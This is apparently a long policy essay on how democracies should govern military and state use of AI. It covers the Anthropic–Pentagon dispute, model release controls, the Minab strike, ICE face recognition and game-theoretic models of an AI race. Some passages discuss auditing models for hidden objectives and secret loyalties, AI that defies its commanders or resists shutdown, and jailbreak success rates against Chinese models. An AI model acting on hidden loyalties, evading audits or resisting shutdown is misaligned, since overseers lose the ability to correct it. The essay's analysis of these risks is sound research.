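Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he rules out two uses absolutely, domestic mass surveillance and domestic mass propaganda. He is less strict about autonomous weapons and AI that plans strategy, because democracies may need both. His main fear about these is that too few "fingers on the button" could let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's help.

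A government could use AI to exploit gaps in current law. In America, officials could probably record conversations in public places without violating the Constitution. Previously nobody could listen to them all, but AI could. Amodei would support new laws, or even a constitutional amendment, to prevent this surveillance. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he adds that autonomous weapons, and any AI that directs them, should have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human commanders.

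The two absolute lines are clear enough for a court to apply, but the broader rule is much vaguer because the same drone army could defend Taiwan or put down protests in Chicago, depending on its orders.

### Who would enforce them?

America's experience with the National Security Agency (NSA) shows how a law meant to limit surveillance can fail. Amodei lists the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act among the protections democracies have built up. Congress passed it in 1978 after earlier abuses, and it created a special court to approve spying. From 2006 that court secretly let the NSA collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. In March 2013 a senator asked the director of national intelligence whether the agency collected data on millions of Americans, and the director said no. Three months later Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the programme to journalists. In 2015 an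 appeals court found it unlawful and Congress ended it.

The limits eventually worked, but only after nine years and only because one person broke the law to reveal the secret. They also depended on the NSA obeying the judges and legislators, which a president with loyal AI forces might not do.

AI companies can write limits into their contracts, as Anthropic tried to do with the Pentagon, but they have an interest in keeping a valuable customer, and a government can turn to a less demanding supplier. Binding rules would have to come from Congress, and the best time to pass them is before a president has much to lose from them.

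*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends spreading access to the best AI. If the president's lawyers and security agencies have it, Congress, the courts and independent inspectors should have equally good systems. An army could also buy AI from several developers, so that a secret loyalty in one developer's AI would not affect all its weapons. Sharing control with other countries would spread power further. But every extra user makes theft of the AI more likely, so wide access conflicts with the secrecy that a long lead requires.

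Audits could look for secret loyalties. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed; it could only chat with the model and could not examine its inner workings or training data. Auditors therefore need deep access, which a classified project might refuse. The compulsory testing that Amodei proposes covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. It would not require a search for secret loyalties, though a test for loss of control might happen to catch a model that secretly served its maker.

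The most direct remedy is AI that refuses illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when their users tell them not to, especially when the user is a government. If a president replaced soldiers with such agents, they would still refuse illegal orders, and could do so more reliably than soldiers because they have no careers or families to threaten.

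But someone has to decide what the law requires. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department told the CIA that it could legally waterboard prisoners. An AI that accepted the government's legal advice would have helped the CIA do so, while one that relied on its own reading of the law would give great influence to the company that trained it. Copies of one model would also tend to make the same decision, so a mistake or a successful trick could affect a whole army at once. And an AI that defies its commanders is close to what people fear when they worry about losing control of AI. It would be safer for the AI to refuse to act but not resist being shut down.

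Anthropic has adopted a version of this idea in Claude's constitution, which compares the model to the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and tells it to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. However, the constitution covers Anthropic's general models, but not all of its specialised ones. A government with a model's weights could also retrain the model to obey.

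## How have democratic governments handled powerful AI so far?

In 2026 the US government punished an AI company for refusing to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It also forced two leading models off the market for 19 days. The same year, it bombed a school during an air campaign in which AI helped choose targets. Journalists exposed much of this and judges blocked some of it, but Congress did little. A German court did better in 2023, when it made legislators narrow what police could do with data-analysis software. None of these governments had decisive AI superiority, so the cases are better evidence of how officials treat limits on their power than of what they would do without rivals.

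### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had little ability to enforce these limits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it could not see what the department asked Claude or switch the model off.

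In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that Congress had written surveillance law before AI changed what surveillance could do. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, replied that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the military.

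On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep hostile suppliers from sabotaging military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the military up to six months to switch. Hegseth told every company that did business with the military to stop working with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, who had written its justification, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

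Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. The government had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation, but later dropped that claim and argued that the company might sabotage a future version. Lin found no evidence for this and concluded that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She added that the department was free to buy its AI from another company.

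In September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on the designation under the other law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority considered the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority worried that an "overly constrained" model might stop working during an operation. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's further concern that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block uses the department considered necessary.

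As a result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, it may not regain the Pentagon's business, because by September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers within weeks, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

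Hegseth's best argument is that "unelected tech executives" should not decide how a democracy fights. A company that could overrule the army would be dangerous. Michael says Anthropic's leaders proposed that the department phone them for permission each time it wanted an exception to the limits, which would have been close to a veto in an emergency. But Anthropic also offered to help the department move to another supplier. Hegseth could have kept full control of the army's decisions by accepting that offer, but he instead tried to cut the company off from thousands of private customers.

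Some democratic checks worked well. Lin suspended the measures within a month. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs in Washington supporting Anthropic, as did the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute. It is hard to imagine so many people publicly defending a Chinese company against Xi Jinping.

But these checks did much more to protect Anthropic's right to criticise the government than to protect anyone from surveillance or autonomous weapons. Neither court had to decide whether the military may use AI for those purposes. The Pentagon also found another supplier within hours of its break with Anthropic, when OpenAI announced its own deal. That deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

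If one company had far better AI than the rest, its refusal would matter more, and so would the government's power to override it. The government faced a milder version of this problem in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. While still defending the ban in court, officials discussed working with the company on the new model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. A government that believed a model could give it decisive superiority would have much more reason to carry out the threat to compel the model's maker.

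### Who may release a model

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the security risks of advanced AI. He invited companies to give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order creates no licensing requirement.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. A company that doesn't know its users' nationalities would therefore struggle to obey such a ban without cutting off Americans too. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

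Meanwhile OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, gave its new GPT-5.6 models only to customers that the government had vetted. RANE (2026) reports that OpenAI went along with this but didn't want it to become "the long-term default".

The administration said it was concerned about security, which was reasonable for models so good at finding software flaws. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were instead punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, takes the limits on OpenAI as a sign that Anthropic was not a special case. That makes punishment a less convincing explanation but doesn't rule it out, because Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers were already using, while OpenAI only had to start with a slow rollout.

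Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, so the argument is mostly about the rules. Just Security argues in an analysis of the order that the president could not lawfully require licences unless a new or existing law gave him the power. It expects courts to stop any attempt quickly. But a company that wants the government to approve its next model has good reason not to sue, and a 19-day ban can end before a judge rules.

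The administration reportedly finished its testing framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In November The Information reported that officials were still withholding information about it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what a model must do to pass, or whether the president's friends and critics face the same test. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a president who controls releases could demand political favours from companies in return for approval. In its view, the American government could soon resemble China's, which decides what content AI products may produce.

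This case is partly encouraging. Anthropic's May paper predicted that a close race would make governments reluctant to regulate, yet an administration that had promised "global dominance" in AI held back two of the country's leading AI companies, even though the restrictions could, as RANE warns, help Chinese competitors. If the danger was real, this was the kind of caution Aschenbrenner hopes a country with a long lead would show.

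A few officials decided who could use some of the world's best AI, under rules that the public could not read. This was a brief and mild form of the exclusive access that could help a group seize power. The models were far too weak for that, and there is no sign that officials tried. The arrangement would be much more dangerous if officials could keep a superintelligent model for themselves during a 30-day review.

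The ban was also aimed at foreigners. An Indonesian hospital that depended on Fable 5 would have lost it overnight, and its patients could not have voted against the people responsible. Countries invited into Amodei's entente would want some assurance that the US government could not withdraw American AI within hours.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed at least 175 people, most of them children. Less than two weeks later, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported that a military investigation had provisionally found the United States responsible, although Trump had suggested otherwise.

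The immediate cause seems to have been outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which officers at US Central Command used to set the coordinates, according to a New York Times report that Futurism summarises. The site had been part of a military base. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that newer satellite pictures showed that walls and a separate entrance had been added for the school. An American analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the people planning the strike missed the analyst's note, partly because the military's computer systems did not share information, according to The Decoder, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times.

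The military planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. Maven gathers intelligence in one place and lets officers plan an attack in minutes instead of hours or days. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports, citing US officials, that the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. The military kept using Claude inside Maven even though Trump had ordered it to stop the day before, but his order allowed time for a changeover.

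People disagree about what Claude did. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up target lists. Semafor's sources blame people for the strike, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The military's investigators were examining whether any AI was to blame.

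Human error and AI could both have contributed. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners had presumably checked many of these targets before the war, but they could have carefully rechecked only a few that day. Software that speeds up planning can also lead forces to act on a wrong address sooner. But AI that compared old and new satellite pictures might have detected the school's walls when people missed them. Without the investigators' findings, nobody outside the military can say whether AI made this strike more or less likely.

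According to Amnesty International USA, Amodei said the strike did not violate Anthropic's limits, whether or not the military had used Claude, because "a human made that final call". This is a fair reading of the limits, but requiring human approval gives people on the ground almost no protection if the person approving the strike has the wrong information. A useful rule would also have to cover how recent the information is and how much time the person has to check it.

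Hegseth said soon after the strike that the United States never targets civilians (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). There is no evidence that anyone meant to hit a school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence still shows a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require.

The formal inquiry has been slow. AP (2026) found that four months after the strike, the administration had not directly accepted blame, even though the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Senate Armed Services Committee backed limiting Hegseth's travel budget until he released them, but he had not done so by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike.

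The free press therefore worked much faster than the institutions that could punish anyone or change the rules. Officials leaked the truth within two weeks, which would have been far less likely under a government that jails reporters. But the families in Minab needed that scrutiny before the strike. If a coalition used AI to win a war in hours, even an honest investigation two weeks later could come too late to affect the outcome.

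### Face recognition in immigration arrests

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people. An officer photographs someone's face, and the app searches government records for a match. The evidence about the app is unusually good because much of it comes from official documents and court testimony.

The Department of Homeland Security published a list of its AI systems in January 2026. It shows that ICE had been using the app since May 2025, although it had not finished assessing the app's effects on the public. According to an internal privacy document obtained by the news site 404 Media, people cannot refuse a scan and the government keeps their photographs for 15 years, even if they are citizens.

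An official testified in an Oregon case that the app had given two different names for the same detained woman, and 404 Media reported that both were wrong. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE had told the committee that officers could trust a match over a birth certificate. The department says the app is lawful, requires a close match and searches only limited immigration records.

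Illinois and Chicago sued the department in January 2026 and said officers had used the app more than 100,000 times. If 1 per cent of those scans were wrong, the app would have misidentified about 1,000 people. The true error rate could be higher or lower, and the government has not published enough information to determine it.

The public learned about the app through journalists, a lawsuit and questions from Congress. Democratic senators proposed a ban in February, by which time ICE had been using the app for nine months. No legislature had debated whether officers should be able to scan anyone they stopped.

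Mobile Fortify matters here because of how officers treat its results. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, automation removed the official who might have noticed an absurd result. With Mobile Fortify, the official is still present, but if Thompson is right, ICE lets officers ignore the best evidence that the app has made a mistake. Better AI would make fewer mistakes, but it would also give officers more reason to stop looking for them. Still, the app uses ordinary face recognition, which has existed for years, so it is weak evidence of what a superintelligent system could do. Officers also scan people one at a time, which is not the mass surveillance that Amodei fears.

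### How a German court narrowed police software

In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that two states, Hesse and Hamburg, had given their police too much freedom to analyse personal data automatically. Hesse's system used Gotham, the Palantir platform on which Maven is also built. It could search several police databases at once and reveal links between people. These databases held data on witnesses and crime victims as well as suspects.

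Hesse argued that the police needed the software to prevent serious crimes such as terrorism. The court accepted this aim as legitimate and did not ban the software. But it held that the more data the police analysed and the more powerful their methods, the more serious and specific the threat had to be. It required legislators to put the main limits into law, and warned that self-learning systems could produce results that nobody could check.

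The court struck down Hamburg's law immediately and gave Hesse until the end of September to rewrite its own. Hesse's parliament passed new rules, which campaigners thought were still too loose, and the state's police kept using Palantir's software. The ruling narrowed this kind of surveillance, but other states, including Bavaria, have since adopted the software too.

The German limits have an advantage over the ones Anthropic tried to put in its contract, because the police cannot escape them by changing software suppliers. The people who brought the case also did not have to prove that the police had analysed their data, which is almost impossible when the analysis is secret. By contrast, in 2013 the US Supreme Court threw out a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups behind it could not show that the government was certain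 to intercept their messages.

The ruling also came more than five years after Hesse started using the system. A delay that long would be too late if AI had already made a government impossible to remove. Germany was also neither at war nor racing a rival for superintelligence. In April 2026 the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's action against Anthropic while the case continued, partly because it did not want to manage how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict". A government seeking decisive AI superiority could ask judges for the same deference for as long as the race lasted.

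## How much extra risk would better values justify?

Better values would justify some extra risk, but less than talk of freedom against tyranny suggests. Suppose a future led by an autocracy would be half as good as one led by democracies, and racing would raise the democracies' chance of leading from 60 to 90 per cent. If a more cautious policy carried a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, racing would be justified at a risk of up to 20 per cent. If the autocratic future were nine tenths as good, that limit would fall to 8 per cent. Both limits assume that racing does not harm democracy at home or provoke a war.

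### A break-even rule

Let D be the value of a future that democracies lead, A the value of one that an autocratic rival leads, and 0 the value of a catastrophe such as human extinction. If democracies race, they lead with probability q, and the risk of catastrophe is r. If they show restraint, they lead with probability p, and the risk is s. The two policies are then worth:

Racing: (1 − r)[qD + (1 − q)A]

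Restraint: (1 − s)[pD + (1 − p)A]

Racing is the better bet as long as r stays below the break-even point:

r* = 1 − (1 − s)[pD + (1 − p)A] / [qD + (1 − q)A]

This example uses D = 100, q = 0.9, p = 0.6 and s = 0.05, which are only illustrative because nobody knows the true figures. If A is 50, restraint is worth 0.95 × (60 + 20) = 76. A race with no risk of catastrophe would be worth 90 + 5 = 95, so racing is better than restraint as long as its risk of catastrophe is below 20%.

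| Value of a rival-led future (A) | Restraint | Racing, if perfectly safe | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 91.2 | 99 | 8% |
| 50 | 76 | 95 | 20% |
| 0 | 57 | 90 | 37% |
| −100 | 19 | 80 | 76% |

People who agree about every technical question can therefore disagree about racing because they disagree about A. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe in a race, based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. With the figures above, a race that dangerous is worth running only if A is below about 66.

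A negative value for A means a future worse than extinction. Few people who dread Chinese dominance would say that of life in China today, so a negative value makes sense only if they expect something far crueller. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes Arthur Compton, a Manhattan Project physicist who discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere. He thought it was better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, which puts A above 0 even for Nazi rule.

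Governments may not agree with Compton. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, describes a hypothetical American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If the government considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will race, since 10 per cent is less than 20. But if it considers a Chinese-led world half as good as the alternative, and expects China to keep control, racing and not racing are equally good.

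The acceptable risk also depends on who is judging it. An Indonesian would have no vote in a future led by democracies or in one led by China, and might value the first at 70 and the second at 60. The break-even risk would then be about 9 per cent. A catastrophe would kill Indonesians as well as Americans, but most of what Americans would gain by winning would not reach Indonesia.

### If the winner stops being democratic

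The rule so far treats a democratic victory as permanent. If there is a chance b that the winning democracy turns autocratic, D becomes (1 − b)D + bA. With A at 50, a 20 per cent chance of backsliding lowers the break-even risk only from 20 to 18 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance lowers it to 15. The effect is small because backsliding reduces the value of a democratic victory under both policies.

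The effect of backsliding is much larger if racing itself makes backsliding more likely, as a secret national project probably would. If b is 20 per cent after a race and zero after restraint, the break-even risk drops to 12 per cent. If b after a race is one in three, better values justify no extra risk, whatever the value of A, because a 90 per cent chance of leading multiplied by a two in three chance of staying democratic is 60 per cent, the same as under restraint.

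When A is very low, backsliding can make the rule favour racing even if extinction is certain. This happens with A at −100 and b at 20 per cent under both policies, because restraint is then worth slightly less than zero. This strange result is a good reason to distrust any argument that relies on a hugely negative A.

The rule also leaves out the possibility that nobody leads. Suppose that under restraint, democracies lead 60 per cent of the time, the rival leads 20 per cent of the time, and the remaining 20 per cent of the time there is a balance of power worth 90. If A is again 50 and there is no backsliding, the break-even risk is 12 per cent instead of 20.

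### How a race trades safety for speed

So far r has been a fixed number, but it depends on how the racers behave. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this behaviour in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

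A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. This is the gap between D and A in a different notation. Enmity is 0.1 if a rival's success is worth 90 per cent as much as the team's own, 0.5 if it is worth half as much, and 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

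Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Cutting safety slightly makes a team more likely to win, which matters more to it when its enmity is greater. But it also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With n teams and enmity e, these effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. For two teams with μ = 1, there is no risk of disaster if enmity is 0.5 or less. The risk is a third when enmity is 0.75 and a half when it is 1.

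More competitors also make the race riskier. Five teams with an enmity of 0.5 would face a 60 per cent risk, compared with none for two teams. Keeping several AI labs in America helps protect against a coup, but in this model it makes a disaster more likely, unless the labs mind losing to one another much less than losing to China.

More surprisingly, the risk can rise when teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams and an enmity of 1, it rises from 50 to 67 per cent. A team that learns it is slightly behind can see exactly what it would gain by cutting corners.

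The model is very simple, and real labs can negotiate. In *AI races*, Ord argues that a race is unlikely to settle at very low levels of safety because everyone has better options. For example, labs could draw lots over who drops out, or agree to publish their safety research. Such agreements seem more plausible for companies, which can sign enforceable contracts, than for two governments that expect each other to cheat.

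### When both sides believe the argument

In this model, believing that a rival's values are terrible counts as high enmity. The argument from values can therefore make a race more dangerous even if the argument is correct. An American official who believes that a Chinese-led future would be nearly worthless has a reason to accept more risk. So does a Chinese official who reads that democracies hope for an "eternal 1991", because the Communist Party sees the Soviet collapse that year as a catastrophe.

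Some influential Americans already talk this way. Transformer quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued against AI safety regulation by writing that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". If he means it literally, he considers Chinese dominance a greater risk than loss of control, and should be willing to trade a good deal of safety for speed. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. The three compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

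None of this shows that A is high. If an autocratic future would be terrible, people need to know that. But building a national strategy on saying so is different from believing it, because rivals hear the strategy too.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each choose to race or pause, and allows catastrophe to be worse than losing. Both race when they are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe. If they fear catastrophe more, both can prefer a pause, but each must trust the other to keep it. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains a smaller advantage, so a state could reduce the pressure to race by credibly promising to leave the loser alone if it won. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding the risk of catastrophe to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

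### The suicide race

Max Tegmark thinks the risk is so high that the values of the two sides hardly matter. He calls the competition a suicide race rather than an arms race, because instead of the winner ending up better off than the loser, both lose massively if either one builds AGI. He reasons in *The Hopium Wars* that a Western race to AGI virtually guarantees a Chinese one, that both sides then cut corners, and that both are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling it.

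If Tegmark is right, r is close to 100 per cent and racing is worth almost nothing, even if D is far greater than A. He supports the third step by arguing that researchers have found control harder than they expected and that companies spend much less on it than on capabilities. These are good reasons to worry, but they don't show that failure is nearly certain. Surveys cited in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* suggest that between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. That is alarming, but far from Tegmark's view. The surveys don't measure how much of the danger comes from racing, which we would need to know to apply the break-even rule.

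A commenter on Tegmark's essay suggests that the real disagreement is over which danger is more likely. The commenter puts Amodei's estimate of the chance of doom at 5 to 25 per cent, and guesses that he sees a 50 to 75 per cent chance of permanent authoritarianism if nobody acts to prevent it. If restraint gave democracies only a 40 per cent chance of leading, the break-even risk with A at 50 would be 30 per cent, so racing would be sensible even if the chance of doom were 25 per cent.

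*The Manhattan Trap* makes an argument that does not depend on an estimate of the risk. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The owner's AI would then have to overpower every rival's army and AI. A slow improvement would give rivals time to copy it or interfere, so the improvement would probably have to be very fast. But fast improvement also makes control hardest, because methods that worked on the previous system may fail on the next one and nobody has time to invent new ones.

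If both governments understood this, Katzke and Futerman argue, they would be in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their made-up example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

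Much depends on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. A government that was sure it could control superintelligence, and that the world would be better under its values, might rate that outcome at 12 instead. It would then race whatever its rival did, and so would a rival that thought the same way. Confidence in their own values can therefore lead both governments to race even if each trusts the other to hold back.

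### Does a lead buy safety?

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic agree that a close race is dangerous and conclude that democracies need a longer lead. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner proposes using part of a two-year lead for safety, by pausing for perhaps six months or by moving a large share of compute from making AI more capable to making it safe. Anthropic describes a lead of 12 to 24 months as breathing room. With that lead, China would not match an American model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

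If they are right, a policy that raises q could also lower r, which would reduce the trade-off. The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports them. When both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, so the risk of disaster is 20 per cent. With an enmity of 1, the same lead allows a safety level of only 0.4, and the risk is 60 per cent. A more hostile rival will take bigger risks to catch up, so the leader needs a longer lead to be equally safe. Strategies that lengthen the lead by treating the rival as a mortal enemy may therefore improve safety less than they appear to.

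A leader also has to be willing to give up some of its lead to reduce risk, and the historical record on this is mixed. By the end of 1944, American investigators had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb had been the main reason for the Manhattan Project, yet only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left it for reasons of conscience. In 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. President Kennedy did, however, order electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, which made them safer without reducing the American lead.

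AI companies have behaved similarly. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, when it was well ahead of its competitors, and spent months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. In May 2024, with Google close behind, it launched GPT-4o a day before Google's annual conference, and employees later complained that the company had squeezed safety tests into about a week. This supports the claim that a lead makes caution easier. But Google is also American, so a long national lead over China would not have given OpenAI more time.

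Anthropic, a leading AI developer, gave up sales for safety when it released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. However, withholding a model from customers is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying development of the next one. In 2026 Anthropic also dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate.

The government would matter most in a national race, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would use a lead as Aschenbrenner hopes. The Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned, meaning that it would pursue the goals people intend. In September 2026 Trump played down calls for a slowdown while boasting that America was ahead of China. The administration did hold back American models that summer, as the last section described, but only for weeks and because of security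 flaws. That was a much smaller step than stopping for six months over loss of control.

America's lead may also be shorter than six months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, lower than most of the estimates given earlier. A pause also gives the rival an opportunity. Under one set of conditions modelled in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the leader fears catastrophe enough to pause, while the country behind keeps racing.

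Many precautions don't require a pause. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, looks at proposed American laws that would require companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test models for dangerous abilities. It estimates that such rules would add about 1 per cent to the cost of training a model, and that the next round might add another 1 per cent. If America can train a model 10 times as large as China's, it could still train one about 9.8 times as large with both rounds in place. Alexander equates the tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, which the rules would shorten by roughly three to six days.

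For precautions like these, p is almost equal to q. If restraint lowered the democracies' chance of leading only from 90 to 88 per cent, the break-even risk with A at 50 would be 6 per cent, just one point above the risk under restraint. A supporter of a democratic lead should therefore want nearly every precaution that reduces the chance of leading so little, however bad the rival's values. Selling chips to China would shrink the lead far more. It could cut America's advantage in newly added compute from about 30 times to less than twice, according to figures that Alexander cites.

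This doesn't settle whether America could take precautions that cause long delays without losing too much of its lead. A six-month pause would use up 30 to 60 times as much of the lead as Alexander's rules. If tests that caused little delay showed that a model was dangerous, somebody would still have to decide whether to stop.

### Would China be more careless?

If Chinese labs are more careless than American ones, a Chinese lead is more likely to end in catastrophe. That is a reason to want an American lead that has little to do with political values. Anthropic made this case in a May 2026 paper, citing test results. When CAISI used a common technique for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. A separate assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse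 requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than leading American models did. As of 2025, none of the 13 top Chinese labs had published test results on those dangers.

The gap between 94 and 8 per cent is too large to dismiss, even though Anthropic competes with these companies. But it is evidence about misuse by people, and a model that refuses to help a terrorist could still deceive its developers. Chinese labs may also have run tests without publishing the results. Their open-weight models make misuse even easier, but many people having access to a slightly weaker model is a different danger from a superintelligence escaping control.

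The June 2026 counterargument, discussed earlier, is that Beijing may be more willing than Washington to stop a dangerous system. Beijing also has more direct authority over its companies. America is better at finding and publicising a danger and China may be better at acting on it, but there is too little evidence to say which advantage would matter more in an emergency.

The break-even rule shows how much this question matters. Suppose that under restraint the risk of catastrophe is still 5 per cent if democracies lead, but 20 per cent if China does. With A at 50, the break-even risk of racing rises only from 20 to 23 per cent. With A at 90, it rises from 8 to 13 per cent. Evidence about safety practice therefore matters most to people who see little difference between the two countries' values. It could persuade someone who rejects the argument from values to support an American lead,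 as long as racing didn't make American labs careless too.

### A rival that fears defeat

A race could also end in war before anyone builds superintelligence. Aschenbrenner himself worries that a China about to lose might attack American data centres. Katzke and Futerman think China could limit such an attack to hacking or conventional missiles, in the hope that America would not reply with nuclear weapons. They cite a war game in which countries that had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

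They see three ways for America to race without a serious risk of war, and each has a problem. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then America would have no rival to race. America might hide its progress, but that would be hard because the project needs enormous data centres and power supplies. Or China might think it could still win, but that requires a close race, in which America would have no lead to use for safety work. The long lead that Aschenbrenner wants for safety would give China the most reason to attack.

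The leader might be tempted to attack too. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals. A country with a temporary lead, convinced that its rival's values are terrible, might want to attack before the rival catches up.

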